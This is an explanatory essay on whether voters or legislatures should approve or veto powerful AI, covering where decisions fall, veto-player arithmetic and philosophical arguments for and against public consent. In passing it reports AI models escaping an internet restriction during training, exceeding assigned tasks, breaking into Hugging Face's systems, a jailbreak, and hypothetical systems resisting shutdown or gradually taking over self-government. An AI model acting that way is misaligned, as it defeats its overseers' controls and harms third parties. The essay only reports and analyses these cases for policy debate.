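# Democratic Approval and Veto of Powerful AI

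## What approving or vetoing AI development means

Democratic approval of AI is the idea that voters, parliaments or bodies that answer to them should decide whether anyone may build very capable artificial intelligence. A democratic veto is the narrower power to stop it. For now, the companies that build the systems make most of these decisions. For example, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that it had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's safety standard, partly because it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI released the next version on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

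OpenAI made both decisions. Under the 2025 version of its internal safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the outcome. These details may have changed, because OpenAI was rewriting the policy in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the company, interprets the terms of the 2025 reorganisation as letting OpenAI's nonprofit parent halt a model's release (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

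The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are public officials, secured those terms, but the terms mostly concern who makes decisions. For example, Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That notice does not by itself let the attorney general decide anything about a model.

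The federal government could have stepped in too. In June 2026 it had forced a rival company, Anthropic, to switch off two models that were already on sale. Congress could pass a law that gives such decisions to an agency or to itself. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that in early December members of Congress still had no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain.

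### What the decision would be about

Powerful AI means AI at or beyond the present frontier, up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which may not exist yet. AGI is a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is one that exceeds people at most of them. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable models of its time.

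These definitions are loose, and a law would have to tighten them. *AGI and Democracy* (2023), by the philosopher Lazar and the former White House adviser Pascal, sets a demanding test for AGI, which is a non-biological system that can perform any cognitive function at the level of the median human or better. It also quotes OpenAI's shorter definition, AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) takes its title from the slogan OpenAI used when it launched the model in September. The slogan is not a legal finding, but if a statute had forbidden AGI without permission, OpenAI would have needed permission that week by its own description of the model. Under a test of "any cognitive function", its lawyers could probably have found some function at which the model falls short.

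The term "superintelligence" has the same problem. AP reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bills in Congress define the word in different ways, so two bans with the same title could cover different AI systems.

### Where a decision can fall

A model passes through several stages, and a public body could approve or veto it at any of them. The body would need to know and control different things at each stage.

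The earliest stage is the data centre, the building full of chips in which companies train and run models. A public body already controls land use, construction permits and connections to the power grid, and a data centre is slow to build and hard to hide. A planning office can learn how much electricity the site will draw, but it is harder to learn what the chips will be used for. The same chips can train a dangerous new model or run a harmless old one, and the owner may not have decided yet. Refusing a data centre can therefore limit how much AI gets built, but it can't easily control which AI gets built.

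The next stage is the training run, in which the developer produces the model by having the chips process huge amounts of data. Nobody knows for certain beforehand what the finished model will be able to do, but training operations can be counted, so laws tend to use a compute threshold as a stand-in. They apply above a set number of training operations, such as 10^25 or 10^26. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 a second in total and reach 10^26 in about 29 days. Ten times as many chips would need under three days. A regulator who wants to veto a run while it is under way therefore has to know about it before it starts, and needs either inspectors on site or a way to make the chips' owner stop.

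At present the developer has both the information about a training run and the power to stop it. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. No outside body could have acted that quickly without a permanent presence inside the company.

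The developer may then use the model internally, for months or indefinitely, before any customer sees it. Public approval should cover this stage too, even though the public has nothing to object to yet. This summer, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that one that played a key role was an unreleased model that OpenAI had not publicly named. A veto on release alone would not have covered that model. To decide about internal use, a public body would need to know that the model exists, what the developer is using it for, and what is in the monitoring logs. In remarks that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished, OpenAI claims to monitor every setting in which Astra acts on its own, including training and evaluation. The records may therefore well exist, but the company holds them.

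Most people picture approval or veto happening at release. At this stage, a body can test the finished model to see what it can do and how well its safeguards hold, and can enforce its decision by restricting the developer's freedom to sell access. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers after the US government asked it to. The government did not yet have standard benchmarks for the security risks of new models, which an executive order had given it until August to write. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic has since promised to hand over models and safety measures for evaluation before release. Those tests depend on the developer's cooperation unless a law compels it.

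The last stage is withdrawal. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export-control directive that suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It judged this jailbreak minor and said other companies' models could match the results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that judgment, but because the government published no reasons, outsiders could not tell who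 was right.

The order worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives up that control, since anyone can copy them and run the model privately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying such a release in 2025, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. It is hard to see how a developer could do that once the weights are on other people's computers.

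A body that waits to decide learns more, because it can test a finished model but not a planned one. Waiting also makes a veto more disruptive. By the time of the June directive, hundreds of millions of people were using Anthropic's model.

### Four kinds of public power

People who call for "democratic control" of AI can mean different things. An approval rule bars anyone from developing a system until an authorised body permits it, while a veto rule allows development until such a body blocks it. Ordinary regulation sets conditions, and developers that meet them may proceed without asking permission. Consultation collects opinions that the developer is free to ignore.

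Most existing AI law regulates AI development. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers how the company determines whether a systemic risk is acceptable, what it reports about its models, and who is responsible for what. Rules of this sort can be strict, but they let the developer decide whether to build a system.

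Consulting the public about AI development is weaker than letting it approve or veto that development. As Lazar and Pascal write, "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control." For example, a developer might convene a citizens' assembly, a body of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and then make recommendations or decisions. The assembly holds real power if a law binds the developer to follow the result, but it is only a source of advice if the developer picks the questions and may set aside the answers.

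The US government used two of these powers on Anthropic's Fable 5 in under three weeks. Anthropic needed no permission to sell the model until the government blocked it on 12 June, which was a veto. After that the model needed a licence, and the Commerce Department dropped this requirement only after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported. That was an approval rule for one product. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it. Yet an earlier executive order had rejected mandatory licensing in favour of a voluntary approach, as The American Conservative's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* noted. No legislature had voted for a licensing system, and officials improvised one under national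 security powers. Whether that counts as democratic is debatable. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process.

### Why the default matters

The approval rule and the veto rule both give a public body the final word, but they produce different results when the public bodies disagree or do nothing.

Political scientists use the term veto player for any person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law or the status quo. For an American federal law, these are usually the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Suppose that three such bodies must all agree before the default changes, and that each independently agrees with probability 0.6. The probability of change is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. In the other 78.4% of cases the default survives, whatever it is, even though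 each body leans towards change. For an even chance of change, each body would have to agree with a probability of about 0.79.

The default can change the outcome even when the bodies' opinions stay the same. Suppose each of the three bodies independently favours allowing development with probability 0.6 and blocking it with probability 0.4. If development is banned unless all three agree to lift the ban, it goes ahead 21.6% of the time (0.6³). If development is allowed unless all three agree to block it, they block it 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so it goes ahead 93.6% of the time. The 72-point gap consists entirely of cases in which the bodies split, so whoever sets the default decides those cases in advance.

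The arithmetic makes the simplifying assumption that the three bodies decide independently. If one party held all three and they always acted together, the change in the first example would happen with probability 0.6, and the default would usually lose. If rival parties held them, the probability could fall well below 0.216. The United States will be closer to the second case in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress while President Trump, who has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, stays in office. The example also ignores Congress's power to override a president with two-thirds of each chamber. Reformers can try again, and three independent attempts at 0.216 each give a 52% chance of at least one success, but they would take six years at one attempt per two-year Congress.

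A statute can relax the veto rule so that any one of the three bodies can block development. One objector can then stop a developer, just as under an approval rule that requires all three to say yes. But if a body doesn't respond because it is busy, deadlocked or unaware, the developer must wait under the approval rule and can proceed under the veto rule. AI develops so quickly that legislatures may fail to respond more often than they approve or object.

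### Democratic capacity

A democracy may have the formal power to approve or veto AI development without being able to use it. Using it requires democratic capacity, which is the ability to learn the facts, form a public will, decide in time, and enforce the decision.

Learning the facts comes first because the companies hold most of them, and learning them is getting harder. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes more difficult as models become more powerful, because it is less clear why they do what they do.

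Forming a public will means turning scattered opinion into an instruction that somebody can carry out. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, but a legislature still has to translate that opinion into a rule. Lawmakers have not even settled whether a federal law should preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter.

Timing also limits who can approve or veto a model. OpenAI went from shelving one model to releasing the next in 50 days. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 within 18 days. Executive officials can keep up with that pace, though in June they did so without giving public reasons. Congress usually can't, unless it decides the general question beforehand and leaves individual cases to an agency.

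Enforcement depends on state capacity, the part of democratic capacity that consists of the staff, skill, money and legal power to carry out decisions. A kill-switch law, for example, needs someone in government who can tell when to order a shutdown and check that it happened. Democratic backsliding, a decline in elections, rights or checks on power within an existing democracy, can also erode these capacities.

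There are four main views on who should decide whether to develop powerful AI. Some people, including Lazar and Pascal, hold that nobody should pursue AGI until the public has explicitly chosen it. Opponents of a public veto hold that governments may deal with the harms AI causes but should have no general power to forbid its development. Others would leave the decision to the developers, who know the systems best, and have them take advice from the public. A fourth group doubts that Western democracies have institutions strong enough to make the decision, whether or not they have the right to.

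## The case for requiring public consent before powerful AI is built

Lazar and Pascal want an approval rule for AGI, which they call a "democratic greenlight". They criticize the public debate for covering only guardrails, the rules that limit a technology's harms. They think guardrails are necessary, but argue that a country could have excellent guardrails on a technology its citizens never wanted.

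Lazar and Pascal start from political equality. In a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. AGI could change economies, politics and communities more than any earlier invention, yet a few people at a few companies are deciding whether to build it. Lazar and Pascal don't think a board of directors can represent everyone whose life AGI would change, however public-spirited the company's charter. They also deny that AGI is inevitable, and cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to slow or stop.

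Lazar and Pascal don't accept public input as a substitute for consent, because the developer could reserve important questions for itself, such as where training data should come from and how to filter it. On many such questions the public interest will conflict with investors' returns, and they expect the investors to win once tens of billions of dollars are at stake. Promises of input are also easy to drop. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI never did this.

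Even if the public approved powerful AI, Lazar and Pascal would want close democratic oversight of its development and a large publicly funded developer working alongside the private ones. In another version of the essay, *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), they warn that people who never decide whether to build powerful AI may sleepwalk into a future they don't want.

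### From a pause to a conditional prohibition

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, made the same complaint about who decides. It asked whether society should automate away all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation, and said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Labs and independent experts would have used the pause to write safety protocols, but voters would still have had nothing to decide. No leading lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

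The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy ...". The public could therefore keep the prohibition in place even if scientists agreed that development would be safe.

In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, says that the proposed prohibition is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. This fairly describes the scientific condition but not the public one, because the public could refuse a system that every scientist considers safe.

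The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether buy-in is strong. A poll, a referendum and an act of Congress could give different answers. The definition of superintelligence is also inconsistent. The introduction to the statement describes it as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the press release requires it to do so on only most such tasks. A system could meet the press release's definition years before it met the introduction's.

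The number of signatures is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 on 22 October 2025. The statement's website showed 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, but about a week later the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015. The two pages probably count different things. Both numbers are tiny compared with an electorate, so polls are better evidence of what the public thinks. The signatures are more useful for showing the breadth of support, since the signatories include both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reported that a coalition repeated the two conditions in March 2026. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include teachers' and actors' unions and a congress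 of Christian leaders.

Some people who want a prohibition care little about consent. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence worldwide because it could kill everyone. If that is right, majority support would not make building it acceptable. Requiring public consent needs separate arguments, and there are four main ones.

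### Those affected should have a say

The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with a puzzle about democracy. A group cannot settle by vote who belongs to it, because it would first have to know who may take part in that vote. Goodin's answer is that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

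1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their important interests.
2. The decision to build AGI affects important interests of nearly everyone alive.
3. Nearly everyone alive has no say in that decision at present.
4. Therefore the present way of making the decision is illegitimate.

*The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas to make a similar argument about systems that already influence loans and university admissions.

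Premise 1 is the weakest. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Inventors also change strangers' lives, and the public never voted on whether to allow the smartphone. Goodin accepted that his principle, taken strictly, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, and many readers take that as a reason to reject the principle.

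A defender can restrict the principle to decisions that threaten other people's basic interests, such as their lives, their livelihoods and their standing as citizens. The woman's choice of husband does not threaten these, and AGI might. But even the restricted principle gives people only a say, which could be just a consultation. It also gives that say to people abroad, who have no vote in the countries where the developers work. Defenders of the consent-first view need an argument about risk to show that people should also have the power to refuse.

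### Nobody may impose a grave risk without authorisation

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, proposed a rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Each person has a right that others not expose her to danger, but the right gives way when the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving is an example. Every driver endangers strangers, but nearly everyone benefits from road transport, and the same traffic laws bind everybody. On this basis one can argue:

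1. Nobody may expose others to a grave risk unless they consent or a fair procedure authorises it on their behalf.
2. Developers who try to build superintelligence expose everyone to a grave risk.
3. Neither the people at risk nor any fair procedure has authorised this.
4. Therefore the developers should not proceed until one of them does.

Premise 2 is unusual because many developers assert it themselves. In November 2026 at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement against Anthropic, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They pointed out that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The warnings could be exaggerated or a form of marketing. But if a company believes its own estimate of the risk, it can hardly object when others expect it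 to act on that estimate.

At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. Truthdig overstates this as a 25% chance that the technology kills everyone, and reports that Elon Musk puts that chance at 20%. Because Amodei's estimate covers more than extinction, the table also shows a figure of 1%, which assumes that only one in 25 of those bad outcomes would kill everyone.

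Some regulators set limits per year, so comparing the 25% risk with those limits requires assuming a period. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, a 25% total is about 2.8% a year (1 − 0.75^(1/10)), and a 1% total is about 0.1% a year.

| Standard for involuntary risk | Risk to one person | How many times larger 25% is | How many times larger 1% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear safety goal, prompt death from an accident at a nearby plant | 5 in 10 million a year | 57,000 | 2,000 |
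| Britain's safety regulator, upper limit for members of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 280 | 10 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, cancer from a contaminated site, upper end of its range | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | 2,500 | 100 |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its figure on the aim that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a person's ordinary risk of accidental death, which was about 5 in 10,000 a year. This goal guides the regulator but is not a condition in each licence. Over ten years, the total chance of disaster would have to be below about 0.1% to meet the British limit and below about 1 in 200,000 to meet the American nuclear goal.

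The comparison is rough because engineers estimate reactor risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas Amodei gave a personal judgement with no method behind it. His number could be far too high, or too low. Regulators also tolerate less risk when one accident could kill many people at once. None of these individual limits accounts for that, so the table is too favourable to the developers in this respect.

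Amodei's figure also covers the whole industry. If Anthropic closed but its rivals carried on, the chance of disaster might fall only from 25% to 24%. Anthropic would then be responsible for one percentage point, which is still ten times the British limit. If its rivals were more careless, the total might rise when Anthropic closed, so Anthropic could say that it makes everyone safer by staying open. But every developer can use this excuse, and the total stays where it is. Only an authority over all of them can reduce it, which is a reason to give the decision to a government rather than leave it to each company.

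Somebody also has to decide how much risk is worth taking. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised researchers who study human extinction for relying on a moral outlook that few other people share, and urged them to democratise their policy recommendations. The criticism applies both to a founder who accepts a 25% chance of disaster for the sake of a utopia and to a safety researcher who would forbid the attempt at 1%, because each puts personal values in place of everyone else's. Cremer and Kemp also worried that fear of extinction can seem to justify extreme measures, and the surveillance needed to enforce a worldwide ban could be one of them. By their reasoning, the public should have to approve a ban as well.

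### An irreversible choice needs a higher bar

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible decision can be better than acting now, even when acting now looks worthwhile. Suppose AGI has a 0.75 probability of turning out well, a gain of 100 units, and a 0.25 probability of turning out badly, a loss of 200. Building it now is worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = 25, which is better than never building it. Now suppose ten years of research would reveal which case is true, but the delay would reduce the gain to 80. Waiting is worth 0.75 × 80 = 60, because society would build AGI only in the good case.

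This result assumes that society can't reverse a bad outcome and that people learn something useful during the ten-year delay. If society could reverse a bad outcome at a loss of 10, building now would be worth 72.5, and waiting would no longer be the better choice. If nobody learned anything during the delay, society would face the same gamble later with a smaller prize, and the gamble would be worth 10 instead of 25. The case for delay therefore depends on the quality of the research done in that time.

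Arrow and Fisher give a reason to wait, not a reason to hold a vote. The political argument adds a claim about consent:

1. A public that can withdraw its consent later can safely give it on weaker grounds.
2. Nobody may be able to reverse the creation of superintelligence.
3. Therefore superintelligence needs stronger authorisation than an ordinary decision, and needs it in advance.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) supports premise 1, although it is about how people can report problems with AI already in use. According to the paper, democratic legitimacy comes partly from citizens' ability to revoke consent. Voters put up with a bad government partly because they can remove it at the next election. Many constitutions are hard to amend for a similar reason. In the United States, an amendment usually needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress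 and then ratification by three-quarters of the states.

Premise 2 fits some systems much better than others. In June the government withdrew Anthropic's Fable 5 within a day, so that release was reversible. Publishing a model's weights or creating a system that can resist shutdown is irreversible. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without limits. The argument therefore justifies a special vote on superintelligence, but not on every new model. Nobody knows which training run will produce the system that cannot be recalled, so a cautious law would have to apply somewhat too early.

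A higher threshold also favours the status quo. If approval needs two-thirds of the public and 60% want to go ahead, the other 40% get their way. This harms the people whom the status quo serves worst, such as patients with diseases that have no treatment yet.

### Safe AGI could still displace self-government

The three arguments so far lose much of their force if AGI turns out to be safe. Lazar and Pascal have one that does not:

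1. A people governs itself only if it can understand, contest and reverse the decisions that bind it.
2. AGI would tend to take those decisions over, even if it did exactly what people asked.
3. Only the people can legitimately give up or redesign their self-government.
4. Therefore only the people can authorise AGI.

They support premise 2 with a story of gradual change in which machines never rebel. An AGI that is better than most people at cognitive work will probably be better at designing and enforcing rules, so clubs, schools and agencies will have good reasons to use it. People will then let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually set their priorities. Each step is sensible, but by the end elections decide very little. A rule that keeps a human in charge may not help much, because research on automation finds that people who supervise a machine tend to fail when they need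 to intervene.

Philosophers in the republican tradition explain why good results would not make up for this. Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, even if that power is never used, so a servant with a kind master is still unfree. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this idea to a superintelligent system with limited powers of government. He checks this arrangement against six requirements, including accountability and people's ability to shut the system down, and finds structural failures on four. He thinks better institutions might repair two of these by limiting the system's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. He sees no institutional fix for the other two, which are that people could not follow the system's reasons or effectively challenge something permanently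 more capable than they are.

Rost considers an AI that holds official authority. A legislature could allow AGI but forbid it to govern, just as it allows consultants but does not let them pass laws. People in the industry now dispute whether such a line would hold. Wang wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and that avoiding it would require the industry to change course. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI #196* that if people cannot avoid handing over power without doing something worse, perhaps they should not build such systems. In *AI #197* he added that rejecting a handover is not a plan for preventing one.

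The argument may also rule out more than its defenders want. John Stuart Mill held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale destroys the freedom that was supposed to justify it. By the same reasoning, if AGI would end self-government, even a majority could not properly vote for it, least of all on behalf of people not yet born. Defenders then have to choose between a permanent ban and approval that leaves people able to refuse later. Lazar and Pascal are closer to the second, since they say AGI is safe for democracy only if human institutions can and do control it.

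### Why a fair procedure has to replace everyone's consent

Taken literally, consent means that everyone agrees. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a proposal rejected by one person in a million would have 8,200 opponents, any of whom could stop it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario with a similar rule, under which an AGI may not affect anyone who has not agreed in advance. It cannot post on social media or operate a robot in public without a human in the loop. Applied beyond AI, the same rule would forbid power stations, new medicines and most roads.

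This is why the risk argument above allows a fair procedure to authorise the risk on people's behalf. Outvoted citizens do not agree to the result, but they had an equal chance to influence it and can try to change it later. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies this idea to the rules that govern a model's behaviour. The political community would adopt those rules in public, publish them with reasons and amend them through public procedures. Thresholds would reserve the most demanding procedures for the most important uses. The proposal covers how a model behaves, not whether to build it, but a similar threshold could limit approval votes to systems near superintelligence.

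An opponent can argue that the fair procedure has already taken place, because Americans elected a president who opposes restraints and a Congress that could have forbidden AGI but did not. Lazar and Pascal call this a choice made passively, by default. Defaults tend to survive when several bodies must agree to change them, so inaction is weak evidence of what any of those bodies wanted. But almost every new product reaches the market without a vote, so this reply has to show that AGI's stakes are special, using the arguments about risk and irreversibility.

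Consent should also be informed, which is difficult for frontier AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that people must know the trade-offs before they can deliberate about them, and at the frontier even the developers do not. Methods of deliberation that worked for genomics or nuclear waste may not carry over. Patients join drug trials whose results nobody knows, but they enrol for one stage at a time and can leave. A public could likewise authorise one stage of AI development and look at the results before authorising the next, although this stops working once a stage includes a step that nobody can reverse.

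*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) places the burden of proof on those who want to build AGI, who would have to show that its risks are manageable. It adds that this does not amount to prohibition, but in practice the two can come close. If nobody can yet measure the risk, developers cannot show that it is manageable and have to wait.

### The costs of not building

A refusal also harms people who did not agree to it. About 62 million people die every year. If AGI would prevent 5% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 3.1 million deaths that could have been prevented. The people who die have not consented to the delay, just as no one has consented to the risk.

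The 3.1 million people who would die because of a year's delay are about 0.04% of the world's population, so the delay saves more of the people now alive than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. If AGI would prevent every death, that threshold rises to about 0.76 points. On these numbers, someone who takes a 25% risk of extinction seriously, and thinks a year of safety research would reduce it by even one point, should accept the delay. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01% should reject it, because even eliminating that risk would not reach the lower threshold.

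Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence reply that most of the benefits do not require AGI, and they favour controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. If they are right, a prohibition would forgo only the remaining benefits. But such tools have become harder to distinguish from AGI. In November an Anthropic mathematician claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and he had worked on it with Claude, the company's general-purpose chatbot.

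Some defenders of consent also distinguish between doing harm and failing to prevent it. A company that kills people in an experiment has wronged them, while a company that never invents a cure has not wronged the people it might have saved. This distinction helps their case less when a government forbids a company to develop a cure, because the government is then doing something to the patients who need it. Those patients can fairly demand that an accountable body make the decision and give its reasons. An approval rule does not guarantee this, since the body can withhold approval by never meeting. A law could set a deadline, but it would have to specify what happens if the body misses it. People who hold that only an explicit yes counts would have to keep the ban in place in that case.

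## The case against a public veto

People can oppose a public veto without thinking powerful AI is safe. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years. He also called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. Yet he is one of the best-known sceptics of AI regulation, and thinks government in a democracy is "meant to be reactive".

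Opponents of a veto worry that majorities would use it against minorities, that voters know too little to use it well, that it would hold back progress, and that officials would abuse it.

### Majorities and minorities

The writer Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, distinguishes pluralist from homogenising democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of the government but can't force one another to live by one contested view of the good life. In a homogenising democracy, the majority treats its own values as the true ones and imposes them on everyone else. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If the whole town votes on every building, it will probably reject the mosque, because most residents think Islam is a false religion. He concludes that democracy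 should protect people from one another's preferences as well as act on them.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what someone wants for herself, from external preferences, which are about what other people should have. If Muslim residents want a mosque and their neighbours want to keep it out, the residents' preference is personal and the neighbours' is largely external. A vote that counts both kinds of preference gives the neighbours a say over the Muslims' lives as well as their own.

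Masley applies the same reasoning to AI. If a quarter of the public likes a product, half hates it and the rest don't care, a simple vote would ban it, which he thinks is obviously wrong. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, so he objects when campaigners against data centres claim that nobody is asking for them.

This argument works well for chatbots, because anyone who dislikes them can mostly avoid them, but nobody could avoid the risks of superintelligence that way. Someone who votes against a dangerous factory next door is asking not to be poisoned, which is a personal preference in Dworkin's sense, and a vote against superintelligence can be like that. Masley himself thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI's gravest risks, and the concentration of power in AI companies, could justify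 interventions he would reject for ordinary technology.

The two kinds of case are hard to separate completely. Subscriptions to current chatbots help pay for future training runs, so a law that blocks only larger models still denies users a better product they would have bought. A majority can also present a dislike as a risk. Masley thinks this has happened with data centres, and that most stories about ruined water and evacuated towns turn out to be unfounded when checked. Some complaints about particular sites may be sound. A pluralist could still accept a veto if the body using it had to name the danger to other people and give evidence for it.

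Masley is also glad that nobody votes on chatbots' opinions. More Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, positively than negatively, and he suspects many of them don't know who Davis was.

### Whether voters know enough

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that this kind of ignorance is rational. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin later estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose a national vote on AI gave each voter the same chance, and the right result was worth $100,000 to her. Learning enough to vote correctly would be worth at most $100,000 ÷ 60 million, or about a sixth of a cent.

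The calculation changes for a voter who cares about other people. If the right result is worth $100,000 to each of 330 million Americans, and she values each person's gain at 1% of her own, an informed vote is worth about $5,500 to her. So Downs's argument explains why selfish voters stay ignorant, but public-spirited voters who believe the stakes are high have a reason to learn about AI.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that ignorant voters wrong the people they govern, just as a jury that ignores the evidence wrongs the defendant even if it reaches the right verdict. He prefers epistocracy, or rule by the informed. In one version, elections continue as before, but a council of people who have passed a competence test can strike down laws. Such a council could overturn a popular ban on AI.

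Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, defends the judgement of large and varied groups in *Democratic Reason* (2013). Part of her case rests on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 49% chance. Nobody knows whether voters' chance of being right about AI would be above or below 50%. Many of them would also get their information from the same few places, so their errors would not be independent.

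Landemore relies more on a 2004 result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled problem solvers that each search for the best answer in their own way. Under certain conditions, a random group beat a group of the best individual performers, because the best performers tended to get stuck at the same points. Those conditions require every member to be fairly capable and to recognise a better answer when someone else finds it. For a question such as whether a new model would resist shutdown, even specialists may not recognise the right answer.

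Brennan has the better argument on technical questions. A random group of citizens is unlikely to know whether a safeguard works and would have to ask people who do. But voters would also decide how much danger to accept for how much benefit, and no exam can identify who is entitled to decide that for everyone else. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. Brennan requires good faith as well as competence, and a panel of people with a stake in the outcome might not meet that standard.

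Officials may not be competent to make the decision either. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had experience with frontier AI. The government had hired a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, then fired them within days.

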